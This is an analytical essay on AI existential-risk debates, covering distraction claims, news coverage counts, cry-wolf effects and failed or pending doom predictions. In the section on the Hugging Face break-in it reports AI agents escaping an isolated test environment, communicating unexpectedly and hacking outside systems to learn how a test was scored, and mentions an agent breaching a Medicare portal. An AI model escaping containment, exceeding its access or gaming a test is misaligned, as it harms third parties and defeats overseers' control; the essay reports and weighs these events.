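| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least this large if the headlines made no difference. Researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as significant. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many tests a few will look significant by chance, so they also report p-values adjusted for the number of tests.

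The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. Their ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harms, and of how likely those harms are, also rose slightly in every estimate, although only the one from Study 1 is still significant after the adjustment. If people had a fixed supply of worry, those ratings should have fallen.

One awkward result is that people in Study 2 who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate risks 0.42 points lower on the ten-point scale (adjusted p = 0.051). The distraction hypothesis predicts this, because a person who has been reading about the end of humanity may find a biased hiring tool small by comparison. The p-value is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, but it should not be interpreted very differently from a p-value of 0.049.

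Study 3, which had more participants, did not reproduce the drop found in Study 2. Its estimate was +0.11 and far from significant. A rough 95 per cent interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a drop as large as the one in Study 2 looks unlikely, but a small one remains possible. Study 3 was not an exact repeat. Half of the participants in Study 2 were British, but none in Study 3 were, and participants in Study 3 rated every statement, while those in Study 2 rated one randomly chosen statement from each category. The paper's title and the flat denials of distraction in its introduction and discussion are therefore a bit stronger than its results. Hoes and Gilardi put it better at the end of their results, where they write that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction.

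Regardless of what they had read, participants in Study 3 thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about the same. This is strange if they took the question literally, since extinction would presumably matter more than misinformation, but maybe many of them never really pictured extinction.

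Arvind Narayanan, who had attacked the pause letter for ignoring real risks, responded to the paper by publicly saying he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, so the experiments weren't the reason. He distinguished the opinions of individuals, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the behavior of coalitions that lobby over policy, but thought the feared distraction had not happened in the coalitions either. He thought the safety and ethics camps had often benefited from each other's work since 2023, even though they were reluctant to cooperate.

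Participants read five headlines once and gave their ratings in the same survey, so the experiments can't show what happens after three years of such headlines. People who feel alarmed on the day may feel bored by the twentieth story. The experiments also left out the scarcity that the critics care about. A survey respondent can worry about everything, whereas an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move something else further back. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about petitions and support for AI policies, but the published analysis is about the three ratings. Their experiments tested whether one worry reduces another, while message tests that compare themes examine which worry is more persuasive.

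Some people in AI safety make the reverse complaint, that arguments about bias have made the word "safety" toxic among Republicans in Washington and so made it harder to get them to listen to warnings about extinction. Their evidence is no better than the evidence for the original complaint was in 2023.

### What newspapers print

Some opponents of regulation also believe that talk of extinction draws attention away from other subjects. Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, claim that existential risk "gets most of the attention, while other risks are downplayed". They use "technopanic" to mean an intense public, political and academic reaction to a new technology. They recount how coverage of generative AI began with copyright and pupils cheating on essays, turned darker in February 2023 when a New York Times columnist described an unsettling conversation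 with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, and peaked that June with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY" on the cover of TIME.

Weiss-Blatt and her co-authors expect frightened politicians to pass strict rules that stifle useful inventions, while Nature's editors expected fear of extinction to help companies escape rules. Either could be right about a particular bill, but the fear can't make regulation both stricter and looser overall.

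Their examples prove that apocalyptic headlines reached respectable publications, but not that such headlines were common. Establishing how common they were requires a count. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected English-language news articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to identify the harms each described. They found 16,312 articles that mentioned at least one negative effect of AI. An article could fall into several categories of harm.

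| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (lost jobs, deception, elections) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, discrimination) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (mental health, over-reliance) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse material, toxic speech) | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

On these figures, existential risk got only a small share of the attention. Among regions, the share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 per cent. It was higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1 per cent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 per cent), although complaints about the distraction come mostly from the left.

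These numbers might support the critics only on the environment. Articles that mentioned existential risk outnumbered those that mentioned AI's environmental damage by almost four to one. But articles about the economy outnumbered the environmental ones by a much wider margin, and the critics do not argue that coverage of unemployment distracts people from carbon emissions.

The percentages are approximate. Allaham and colleagues could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they had found, mostly because of paywalls, so the more expensive newspapers are probably underrepresented. GPT-4o also sorted the harms with mediocre accuracy, putting 14.6 per cent of the 1,060 that two of the researchers had classified by hand into a plainly wrong category. Even so, the true share would have to be several times higher for "most of the attention" to be accurate.

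Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos used different categories in a second study of six countries, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). The machine's labels matched those of the human coders much better this time, but the category closest to extinction risk was broader. It covered the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems, and accounted for 20 per cent of American articles on AI's harms, against 37.3 per cent for socioeconomic and environmental harms and 31.1 per cent for malicious use. Much of that 20 per cent has nothing to do with extinction, so it should not be quoted as the share of doom coverage. Left-leaning outlets tended to write about chatbots with weak guardrails, while right-leaning ones wrote about human extinction.

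A count of articles also gives a TIME cover the same weight as four paragraphs on an inside page. And it averages over almost three years, so it could hide a few weeks in the spring of 2023 when extinction pushed other stories out. A critic who says that doom dominated the debate during those weeks may well be right, but the count contradicts the claim that it dominates coverage in general.

### The argument premise by premise

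Critics usually mean something more institutional by distraction than a reader's mood or a newspaper's mix of stories. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, tried to write the argument down properly. One of them, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so they aren't a neutral jury. But they set out each step, which makes it easy to see where one might disagree. They start from the premise that talk of existential risk has four effects:

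- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- Technology executives dominate the policy debate while asking to regulate themselves.
- AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
- Political leaders aim their bills at AI that doesn't exist yet.

Swoboda and colleagues then add the premise that talk with these effects distracts from the real harms of today's AI. The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract from present harms.

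Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from its 2022 level, to $25.2 billion. Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that fear of extinction caused this. They offer a simpler explanation: ChatGPT excited investors, and the rush of development then frightened people. I also find that more plausible, though it doesn't rule out a small contribution from the fear. They point out that extra investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones, but they don't show that it did.

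They point out that academics, politicians and people from civil society signed the Center for AI Safety's statement alongside executives. This reply is weak, because signing a public statement doesn't give someone access to ministers. Their better reply is that tobacco and energy executives dominated the policy debates about their own industries while playing down the dangers, so executives evidently don't need to warn of extinction to influence policy. They concede that executives who push for self-regulation can draw effort away from present harms.

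Both sides offer only a few anecdotes about what companies choose to talk about, too few to establish what companies do in general. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called the biased and historically inaccurate pictures from its Gemini model "unacceptable" and that the company took the feature offline. They also cite whistleblowers who complained that OpenAI's staff agreements stopped them from telling regulators about safety risks, which would make little sense if the company wanted to spread fear. Hanna and Bender could point to the summer of 2023, when AI executives met President Biden and made voluntary commitments that the two critics thought toothless and too focused on theoretical threats.

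The distraction argument is weakest on legislation. Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, five months after the statement on extinction, dealt with bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights, privacy and interference in elections, though introducing bills is weaker evidence than passing them. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, and vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models. One of his reasons was close to the distraction argument itself: a law about the largest models could miss dangers from smaller, specialised ones. If talk of extinction had drawn politicians away from present harms, we would expect them to have put catastrophic risks first.

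These examples are American and stop in 2024. President Trump has since rescinded Biden's order, as Allaham and colleagues note. People who care about algorithmic bias lost a good deal as a result, but he presumably did not rescind it because he feared extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues also deny that the four effects would add up to distraction, since attention isn't always zero-sum and worry about one danger of AI can spread to others. They admit there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing toxic text from a dataset might help with bias but do nothing about a system that escapes human control.

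I think their reconstruction is unfair to the critics in one respect. Richards and colleagues need to assume only that legislatures can pass a limited number of laws, that foundations can fund a limited number of grants, and that a new top priority must displace something. Their argument doesn't depend on any of the four effects. This version is simpler and harder to refute by citing what executives say. Testing it requires looking at where the money and attention went.

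### Searches, followers and grants

Swoboda and colleagues rely on an analysis from late 2023 for this conclusion, so the two shouldn't count as independent findings. The analyst works in AI governance, leans towards the existential-risk camp, and calls each strand of the evidence weak.

A simple statistical model of Google searches since January 2022 estimates how searches for present harms, and for the people and groups who work on them, changed with interest in existential risk, after accounting for general interest in AI. For most topics the effect was indistinguishable from zero. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by 0.3, while searches rose by 0.3 for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and by 0.4 for Emily Bender. Talk of existential risk, which Bender objects to, may therefore have made her better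 known, but the model assumes that nothing else drove both kinds of search, which is surely false. Bender and Narayanan also gained Twitter followers unusually fast around the time that extinction was in the news, perhaps because journalists wanted somebody to disagree with Hinton.

The grants are more relevant. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $0.2 million in 2020 and $1.33 million over three years in August 2023. It gave Hanna's institute $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in August 2023. That November, ten American philanthropies announced plans to spend more than $200 million on AI's present harms.

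So the funding didn't disappear, at least not at once. But foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, and those made in August 2023 may reflect what trustees thought before anyone signed the extinction letters. Interest in every aspect of AI was also growing. We can't determine from these figures whether the Algorithmic Justice League would have received much more or much less without the letters. A comparable count for 2025 or 2026 would be useful because the warnings have become far louder since 2023, but none has turned up.

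### Seats and agendas

The critics' remaining argument concerns resources that are in fact limited, such as seats at a conference. Before the British AI summit of November 2023, Nature's editors asked that it include researchers who study AI's harms and people from the communities most at risk of them, in a passage that Marginal Revolution quotes disapprovingly. Three of the summit's four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The fourth covered democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality together.

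This is the best single piece of evidence for distraction, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments don't rebut it, because the public can go on worrying about bias while ministers spend the day on something else. The organisers said they did not mean to belittle bias or misinformation, and that other international bodies and national governments were already dealing with those. That defence is reasonable if those other efforts work. Swoboda and colleagues compare the event to a climate summit, where nobody expects equal time for habitat loss. But climate scientists broadly agree that global warming deserves a summit, and AI researchers in 2023 had no such agreement about extinction.

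The complaint about who gets invited to the discussion is also partly separate from the complaint about extinction. University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* describes a paper in which academic ethicists accuse technology leaders and "spotlight-seeking luminaries" of monopolising the discussion, and blame the reporters who invite them. If those leaders stopped mentioning extinction, they would still be rich and famous, and governments would probably still invite them, perhaps to talk about growth. The ethicists would need their own argument for being included, and they have a good one, because the people a system has already harmed know things about it that its makers don't.

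People who fear extinction often answer that the two agendas overlap. Jan Brauner and Alan Chan, both doctoral researchers working on AI safety at the time, made this case in TIME two months after the Nature editorial. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* argued that dealing with AI's current problems could help prevent the extinction threats. This seems right for some measures. An agency with the power to inspect a model can look for both racial bias and dangerous abilities. The argument fails for others, most obviously the open release of models. Many researchers who study present harms want models open so that outsiders can examine them, while someone who fears that a model could help to kill millions wants access to the strongest ones restricted. A legislature can't satisfy both, so it has to decide how likely the catastrophe is.

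## Failed predictions and the cost of false alarms

A legislator who has to estimate the risk of catastrophe will usually rely on people who claim to know, and an obvious way to judge those people is by their past predictions. Many critics think AI doomers have a dismal record. They also expect a cry-wolf effect, in which each failed warning makes the public less willing to listen to the next.

Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, quotes a 2026 essay by the writer Casey Mock, who finds the doomers' predictions "nearly without exception, wrong". Mock's main complaint is that doomers imagine the future much as fan fiction does, leaving out bad faith, impulse and petty rivalry. Mock says they warned for years about machines that disobey their makers but apparently never considered what the people now running the American government would do with such machines. Marcus adds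 that we may end up with a "boy-who-cried wolf situation" when artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at most mental tasks, arrives. The New York Times columnist Kevin Roose has said that people discount the warnings because "systems keep being released and keep not ending the world".

In the fable of the boy who cried wolf, a wolf eventually comes and nobody believes the boy. Critics who use the fable to argue that AI poses no danger overlook this ending. People who think AI really could kill everyone have the most reason to worry about false alarms, because false alarms could lead the public to ignore a real warning.

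### How a false alarm lowers trust

An invented example shows how a reasonable listener could come to ignore a warning. The numbers are only an illustration.

Anna hears a researcher warn that a new AI model is dangerous. Before the warning, she thought there was a 5 per cent chance that it was. She is 90 per cent sure that the researcher is selective, warning about 90 per cent of dangerous models and only 10 per cent of safe ones. If he isn't, she suspects that he warns about every model.

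If the model is dangerous, the chance that he warns her is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.91. If it is safe, the chance is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the chance of danger after the warning:

(0.05 × 0.91) ÷ (0.05 × 0.91 + 0.95 × 0.19) = 0.20

So the warning raises her estimate from 5 to about 20 per cent. The model then turns out to be safe. A discriminating researcher would seldom warn about a safe model, while one who warns about everything always would, so her confidence that he is discriminating falls from 90 per cent to (0.9 × 0.1) ÷ 0.19, or 47 per cent. When he warns her about another model, which she also thought 5 per cent likely to be dangerous, she repeats the calculation with 47 per cent in place of 90.

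| False alarms so far | Her confidence that he is discriminating | Her estimate of the danger after his next warning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 20% |
| 1 | 47% | 8% |
| 2 | 8% | 5.3% |

After two false alarms, Anna learns almost nothing from the researcher's warnings. The false alarms haven't convinced her that AI is safe, though, because her estimate only falls back towards the 5 per cent she started with. The researcher can recover by letting a model pass without a warning. Anna then knows that he doesn't warn about everything, and his next warning will lift her estimate to 32 per cent. People who worry about AI therefore have a selfish reason to say publicly when they think a new model is harmless.

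The example assumes that Anna finds out whether each warning was right, which is often difficult. A danger that people avert can look like a false alarm. Before 2000, programmers spent more than a decade fixing software that stored years as two digits. When little went wrong on 1 January 2000, many people concluded that the millennium bug had been a silly panic. The example also treats every model as a separate case, but someone who fears a superintelligence in the 2030s has not raised a false alarm just because GPT-5 turned out to be harmless.

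### What tornado warnings show

Tornado warnings are a good test of the effect because they are frequent, they expire within hours, and about three-quarters of those issued in the United States are false alarms. Research on them has had mixed results.

The economists Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared casualties from American tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. After adjusting for other differences, they found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. Deaths are the most important outcome, but they don't show how people responded to the warnings. The areas may also have differed in ways the model did not include.

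*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested how false alarms affect decisions. Participants used a temperature forecast and computer advice to decide each night whether to salt a town's roads. Very high and very low rates of false alarms both led to worse decisions, and a slight reduction in false alarms made no significant difference. Adding the probability of frost to the forecast made participants more likely to follow the advice and improved their decisions.

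Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, where tornadoes are common. Residents thought tornado warnings were more accurate than they were, and the actual false alarm rate in their county did not predict whether they reported taking shelter. Self-reported behaviour is weaker evidence than death counts, but if most residents don't know how often the warnings are wrong, false alarms are unlikely to discourage them much from taking shelter.

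A few false alarms therefore probably damage a warner's credibility less than Anna's arithmetic suggests, although many may lead to deaths. Tornado warnings are only loosely comparable to AI warnings, because everybody agrees that tornadoes exist, and a person who distrusts the forecaster can still look at the sky. Most people have no such way to check a warning about superintelligence, so trust in the speaker may matter more. The road-salting experiment also gives some support to researchers who attach a percentage to their fears, although critics dislike this.

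### A century of apocalypses

Some critics hold it against AI researchers that other people's warnings about other technologies failed. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* lists nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming, all of which were supposed to destroy civilization, and concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply".

The essay traces the habit to the period after the First World War. Only then did writers everywhere begin to expect that ever more powerful weapons would destroy civilization. Factories and steam engines had caused no popular fear that technology would end the world. Victorian intellectuals had worried that coal would run out and industrial civilization would end with it, but the public took little notice. Some of the postwar writers correctly predicted the indiscriminate bombing of cities, but they greatly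 overestimated what it would achieve. The fear helped create the League of Nations and a treaty that limited the building of warships.

These interwar forecasts show that people can be right about a new weapon even when they wrongly predict that it will end the world. Statesmen acted on the forecasts, which makes it harder to dismiss a warning as useless because the worst did not happen.

Past alarms were not necessarily false. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* relays a New York Times essay that places Coxon at the end of a series of apocalyptic prophecies that starts with Greta Thunberg and continues through the pandemic. Covid did not end civilization, but it killed millions of people, and those who were alarmed in February 2020 were right to be. Nobody would be left to read a list of extinction warnings if one had come true. Every such list therefore shows only failures, however dangerous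 the past was, which makes the record less reassuring than it looks.

The comparison also depends on what people were afraid of. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* cites the scribes who smashed early printing presses, but they feared for their jobs. The investor Sarah Guo has claimed that people once considered everything from trains to electricity "the end of the world". A safety advocate who looked for these panics found Victorian doctors who thought train travel could drive passengers mad, and New Yorkers who were angry about electric wires after one killed a repairman in public. Neither group expected human extinction. In 2008 a man in Hawaii did sue to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, for fear that it would create a black hole and swallow the Earth. Physicists agreed that he was wrong, but AI researchers have not agreed that fears of extinction from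 AI are wrong.

Past panics are still a reason to start with a low estimate, as Anna did with her 5 per cent, and to want good evidence before raising it. But they can't settle the matter unless we also look at that evidence. Freitas-Groff (2018) made this reply in *Why Can't Steven Pinker and AI Safety Altruists Get Along?* when Pinker first criticised AI fears, arguing that many mistaken predictions in the past "can't lead us to write off all such worries".

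### Scoring the warnings about AI

In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but held back the full version because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages, and when it published the largest that November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI's warning was about misinformation, though critics often cite it as a failed prophecy of doom. It failed as a warning about GPT-2, but later models did make convincing fake text cheap to produce.

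Failed predictions of actual catastrophe are harder to find. The same safety advocate asked Twitter users for specific predictions of an AI disaster that had proved false, and received none that fitted. This is weak evidence, since fewer than 10,000 people saw the request and many probably shared the advocate's views. One prediction about a different technology did clearly fail. In 2022 the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel pointed out that Yudkowsky, at about 20, had expected powerful nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result.

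The failed predictions that critics cite are mostly old calls for regulation. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit, proposed strict duties for developers of models trained with as few as 10²³ computing operations, arguing that such models might pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above that threshold for anyone to download, and nothing terrible followed. The threshold was far too low, but proposing a precaution isn't the same as predicting a disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz has parodied this confusion with a villager who sees no wolves, hears a proposal to post a lookout and tells everyone to stop crying wolf. Still, people who remember the proposal and the harmless models may reasonably trust the next proposal less.

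The table scores ten well-known warnings. It is a selection, so the number under each verdict means little.

| Warning | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019: people could use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake text | Failed | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse |
| Yudkowsky, about 1999: nanotechnology by 2010, with extinction as the default | Failed | The technology did not arrive |
| Doomers, for many years: an AI without malice will pursue its goal in harmful ways | Borne out on a small scale | AI agents broke into Hugging Face |
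| Many people: governments will use AI for war and repression | Borne out | Anthropic disclosed such uses by Iran and China, according to GZERO Media |
| Hinton, 2023: AI smarter than people within 5 to 20 years | Not yet due | The period runs from 2028 to 2043 |
| AI 2027, 2025: one ending has AI exterminate humanity | Not yet due | The killing happens in mid-2030 |
| Amodei, 2026: within a year, a swarm of AIs could be capable of taking over the internet | Not yet due | The year ends in September 2027 |
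| Hubinger, 2026: a chance above 10 per cent of extinction within a decade | Not yet due | The decade ends in 2036 |
| Yudkowsky: AI could improve itself and overpower humanity at any point | Too vague | He gives no date |
| Hinton, 2026: Congress has "maybe a year" left to act | Too vague | Nobody could tell when the chance had passed |

The deadlines for most of the frightening predictions haven't passed, so Mock's verdict is premature. But safety researchers can't claim a good record of predicting catastrophe either. The warnings that came true were the more general ones, which were easier to get right.

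Surviving one year is only weak evidence against Hubinger's forecast. If the risk is the same every year, a 10 per cent chance of extinction over a decade means about 1 per cent a year, so Hubinger himself should be about 99 per cent confident of surviving the first. A reader who starts evenly split between his figure and no risk at all should put the probability of "no risk" at 50.3 per cent after one year of survival and about 53 per cent after ten. If the forecast were instead a 90 per cent chance of extinction within ten years, surviving the decade would move the same reader to 91 per cent for "no risk".

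Reporters can also make a forecast appear to fail by misstating its deadline. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) says a researcher at Anthropic put the chance at more than 10 per cent by the next football World Cup, in 2030. But Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* says Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade. Coxon did mention the end of this decade, but gave no percentage in the post that Prospect quotes. Readers who remember the Irish Times' version may conclude in 2030 that Hubinger was wrong, about six years before the period the estimate covers ends.

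It would be a similar mistake to treat AI 2027 as refuted if 2027 passes quietly. In late November 2026, Pinker remarked that 2027 was about six weeks away, and quoted the scenario's authors as calling it their "modal (most likely) year at the time of publication". That means only that they thought 2027 more likely than any other single year. As Pinker also mentions, their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were somewhat later. In the scenario itself, people are still alive at the start of 2030. Even so, the authors will look less credible if 2027 passes quietly.

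### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, were taking a test in an environment meant to isolate them from one another. They found ways to communicate that OpenAI had not anticipated, got out of the environment, and hacked Hugging Face and OpenAI's infrastructure. According to Singal, OpenAI did not notice until Hugging Face told it. METR investigated and found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored, rather than stealing the answers, as early reports had claimed.

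Doomers had long argued that an AI can do harm without malice by pursuing a goal too far. That general warning came partly true in this case, when hundreds of agents committed a serious crime in pursuit of a mundane goal, a test score.

Sceptics think the episode is weak evidence that AI could cause extinction. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk raised it with Kaplan, an AI expert who teaches at Stanford. Kaplan thinks highly of what AI can do, but considers extinction by AI about as likely as aliens landing tomorrow. TechCentral.ie's *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* calls the breach extremely bad but blames feeble security, and argues that a language model can't decide to wipe out humanity because it has no mind. Korman (2026), in *AI Doom Is Not Cybersecurity*, draws a similar lesson from an OpenAI agent's later breach of a Medicare portal.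 He thinks the real danger is mundane and that the laboratories' fixation on a coming "machine god" is making it worse.

Weak security explains how the agents got in but not why they tried, which is the part the doomers predicted. Whether the agents have minds matters little to the company they hacked. Kaplan has a stronger case that the break-in doesn't show that a more capable system would form lasting goals, defeat people who tried to switch it off, or kill everyone. The doomers deserve credit for predicting this kind of behavior, but not yet for predicting the catastrophe they expect to follow. Big Technology takes roughly this position, treating the break-in as a glimpse of what worried researchers fear while insisting that the rest remains speculation.

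### Pinker, Alexander and the sceptics' own record

In September 2026 Scott Alexander, a co-author of AI 2027, challenged Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), saying that debates are a spectator sport that rewards clever insults, and that bets should be about verifiable predictions, not about which speaker an audience prefers. He apologised for any offence and denied ever having called Alexander paranoid. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, and said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

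According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险*, a Chinese report of the letter, Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected companies to release products so recklessly. He found it ironic that many of the people driving the race came from the community that had warned about it. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. To address them, he wants careful safety engineering, independent oversight, accountability and human control, and he thinks doomsday stories help with none of them. Many people in AI safety would support most of these measures. Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction at 20 per cent, would add an international agreement to slow development.

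Alexander replied with a list of Pinker's misses. In 2019, around the time of GPT-2, Pinker doubted that AI would get much more intelligent. In 2022 Gary Marcus observed that GPT-3 couldn't reliably work out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to two others. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, but Pinker did not, and GPT-4 got the answer right. In 2023 Pinker noted that current models could not infer that a person alive in the morning and the evening was also alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that progress would be exponential. Alexander now credits an unreleased OpenAI model with solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the motion of fluids. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, Aaronson recalls that in 2022 he and Alexander were more impressed by GPT-3's abilities than by its blunders, while the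 sceptics had the opposite reaction.

Alexander also answers Pinker's claim that intelligence isn't a single quantity. He cites a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, which found that one general factor explains about 80 per cent of the variation in AI models' scores on a benchmark. Models that translate better also tend to write better sonnets and forecast politics better. He grants that AI will for a time be better than people at some things and worse at others. He also accepts that progress will eventually level off, but sees no reason why it should do so just below human ability.

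Alexander's side has clearly predicted AI capabilities better. Marcus has a similar problem. In the summer of 2025 he wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which language models truly acted without human intervention. About a year later, OpenAI's agents organised a burglary. But his main forecast, that nobody would fix all the models' weaknesses within two to three years, runs until 2027 or 2028.

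A good record of predicting AI capabilities doesn't show that AI will kill everyone, because that claim needs further steps. Pinker's deeper objection is to those steps. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes a statement from that year in which he accused the doomers of piling one dubious assumption on another, in arguments "unmoored" from psychology, evolutionary biology and the history of technology. Some of those assumptions could be false even if GPT-6 is as clever as Alexander thinks. Neither man's view on extinction has been tested yet.

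### Whether people have stopped listening

Coxon's resignation in September 2026 drew wide attention, which suggests that the public had not learnt to ignore these warnings. Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists the people who had left AI companies with similar warnings before him: Hinton in 2023, Daniel Kokotajlo in 2024, then William Saunders, Steve Adler and, early in 2026, Mrinank Sharma. Coxon was younger and far less eminent than Hinton, and said little that was new. Yet he appeared on national television, Barack Obama urged Democrats to focus on AI risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of 20 years.

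This is hard to reconcile with a strong cry-wolf effect. Nobody knows for certain why people listened to Coxon. Noahpinion's guesses are the Hugging Face attack, AI's success on a famous mathematical problem, and a general sense that the systems had become much more intelligent. In Anna's terms, the news may have raised her estimate before anybody warned her, and the earlier warnings had done little damage to credibility because few of them had a deadline that had passed.

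A warning can get attention without being believed. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* describes AI critics, mostly on the left, who reflexively dismissed Coxon's warning as another industry scare. Marcus thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon but did not dismiss him, which is a sensible way to treat a speaker who may be wrong about the date.

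The main test of these warnings will come as their deadlines pass. The safety advocate who searched for failed predictions has already agreed that critics may fairly accuse the movement of having cried wolf if no AI capable of disempowering humanity exists by about 2035. Hinton set a much shorter deadline when he warned that Congress has "maybe a year", as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reported in November 2026. If Congress does nothing and 2027 ends without a disaster, Hinton could honestly maintain that the chance to act has gone, but most of his audience would see only another deadline that had passed.

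## Probabilities of doom and claims that cannot be tested

Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance of human extinction within a decade became news in itself, as in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Geoffrey Hinton defended such a figure in a BBC interview and also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

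Critics say that putting a number on the chance of extinction is overclaiming. A weather forecaster has records of thousands of days, so anyone can check whether it rained on about a tenth of those when she gave a 10 per cent chance of rain. No such records exist for extinction, but many listeners will hear a 10 per cent chance of it in the same way. Some researchers are uneasy about their own figures. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent or more and thinks that absurdly high. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss.

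### Where a probability can come from

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who had attacked the pause letter a year earlier, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that none of the published figures can justify a policy. They don't object to forecasting as research, or to companies using forecasts privately. But they think a government that restricts what people may do owes them a reason, and that an expert's hunch isn't good enough. They examine the ways a forecaster could persuade a sceptic.

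The usual way to estimate a probability is to count past cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might vary by a fifth depending on which drivers it counts. Nothing similar to extinction by AI has happened. Forecasters have tried comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths, but we can't infer from these whether anyone can build a superintelligence or keep control of it.

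A forecaster can also work from a theory of how the event would come about, as astronomers do with asteroids. They have seen thousands of small impacts, from which they can estimate how often large ones occur, and they can use physics to work out roughly how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. AI has no comparable theory, but people have built models anyway. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, combines estimates for a chain of steps and arrives at a 1.6 per cent risk of catastrophe, but warns that such averages mislead when the inputs are very uncertain. Someone who is 90 per cent sure that the risk is 0.1 per cent, and otherwise thinks it is 20 per cent, has an average estimate of about 2 per cent, even though she thinks 0.1 per cent is far more likely. Even if the arithmetic in such a model is correct, the result is still a guess because the inputs are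 guesses.

The remaining way to estimate the risk is expert judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor think the best exercise of this kind was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25 to 12 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of predicting events such as elections and wars, put it at 0.38 per cent. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another and could earn money for doing so, but few changed their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' reasons and found the same speculation that anyone might offer about superintelligent AI.

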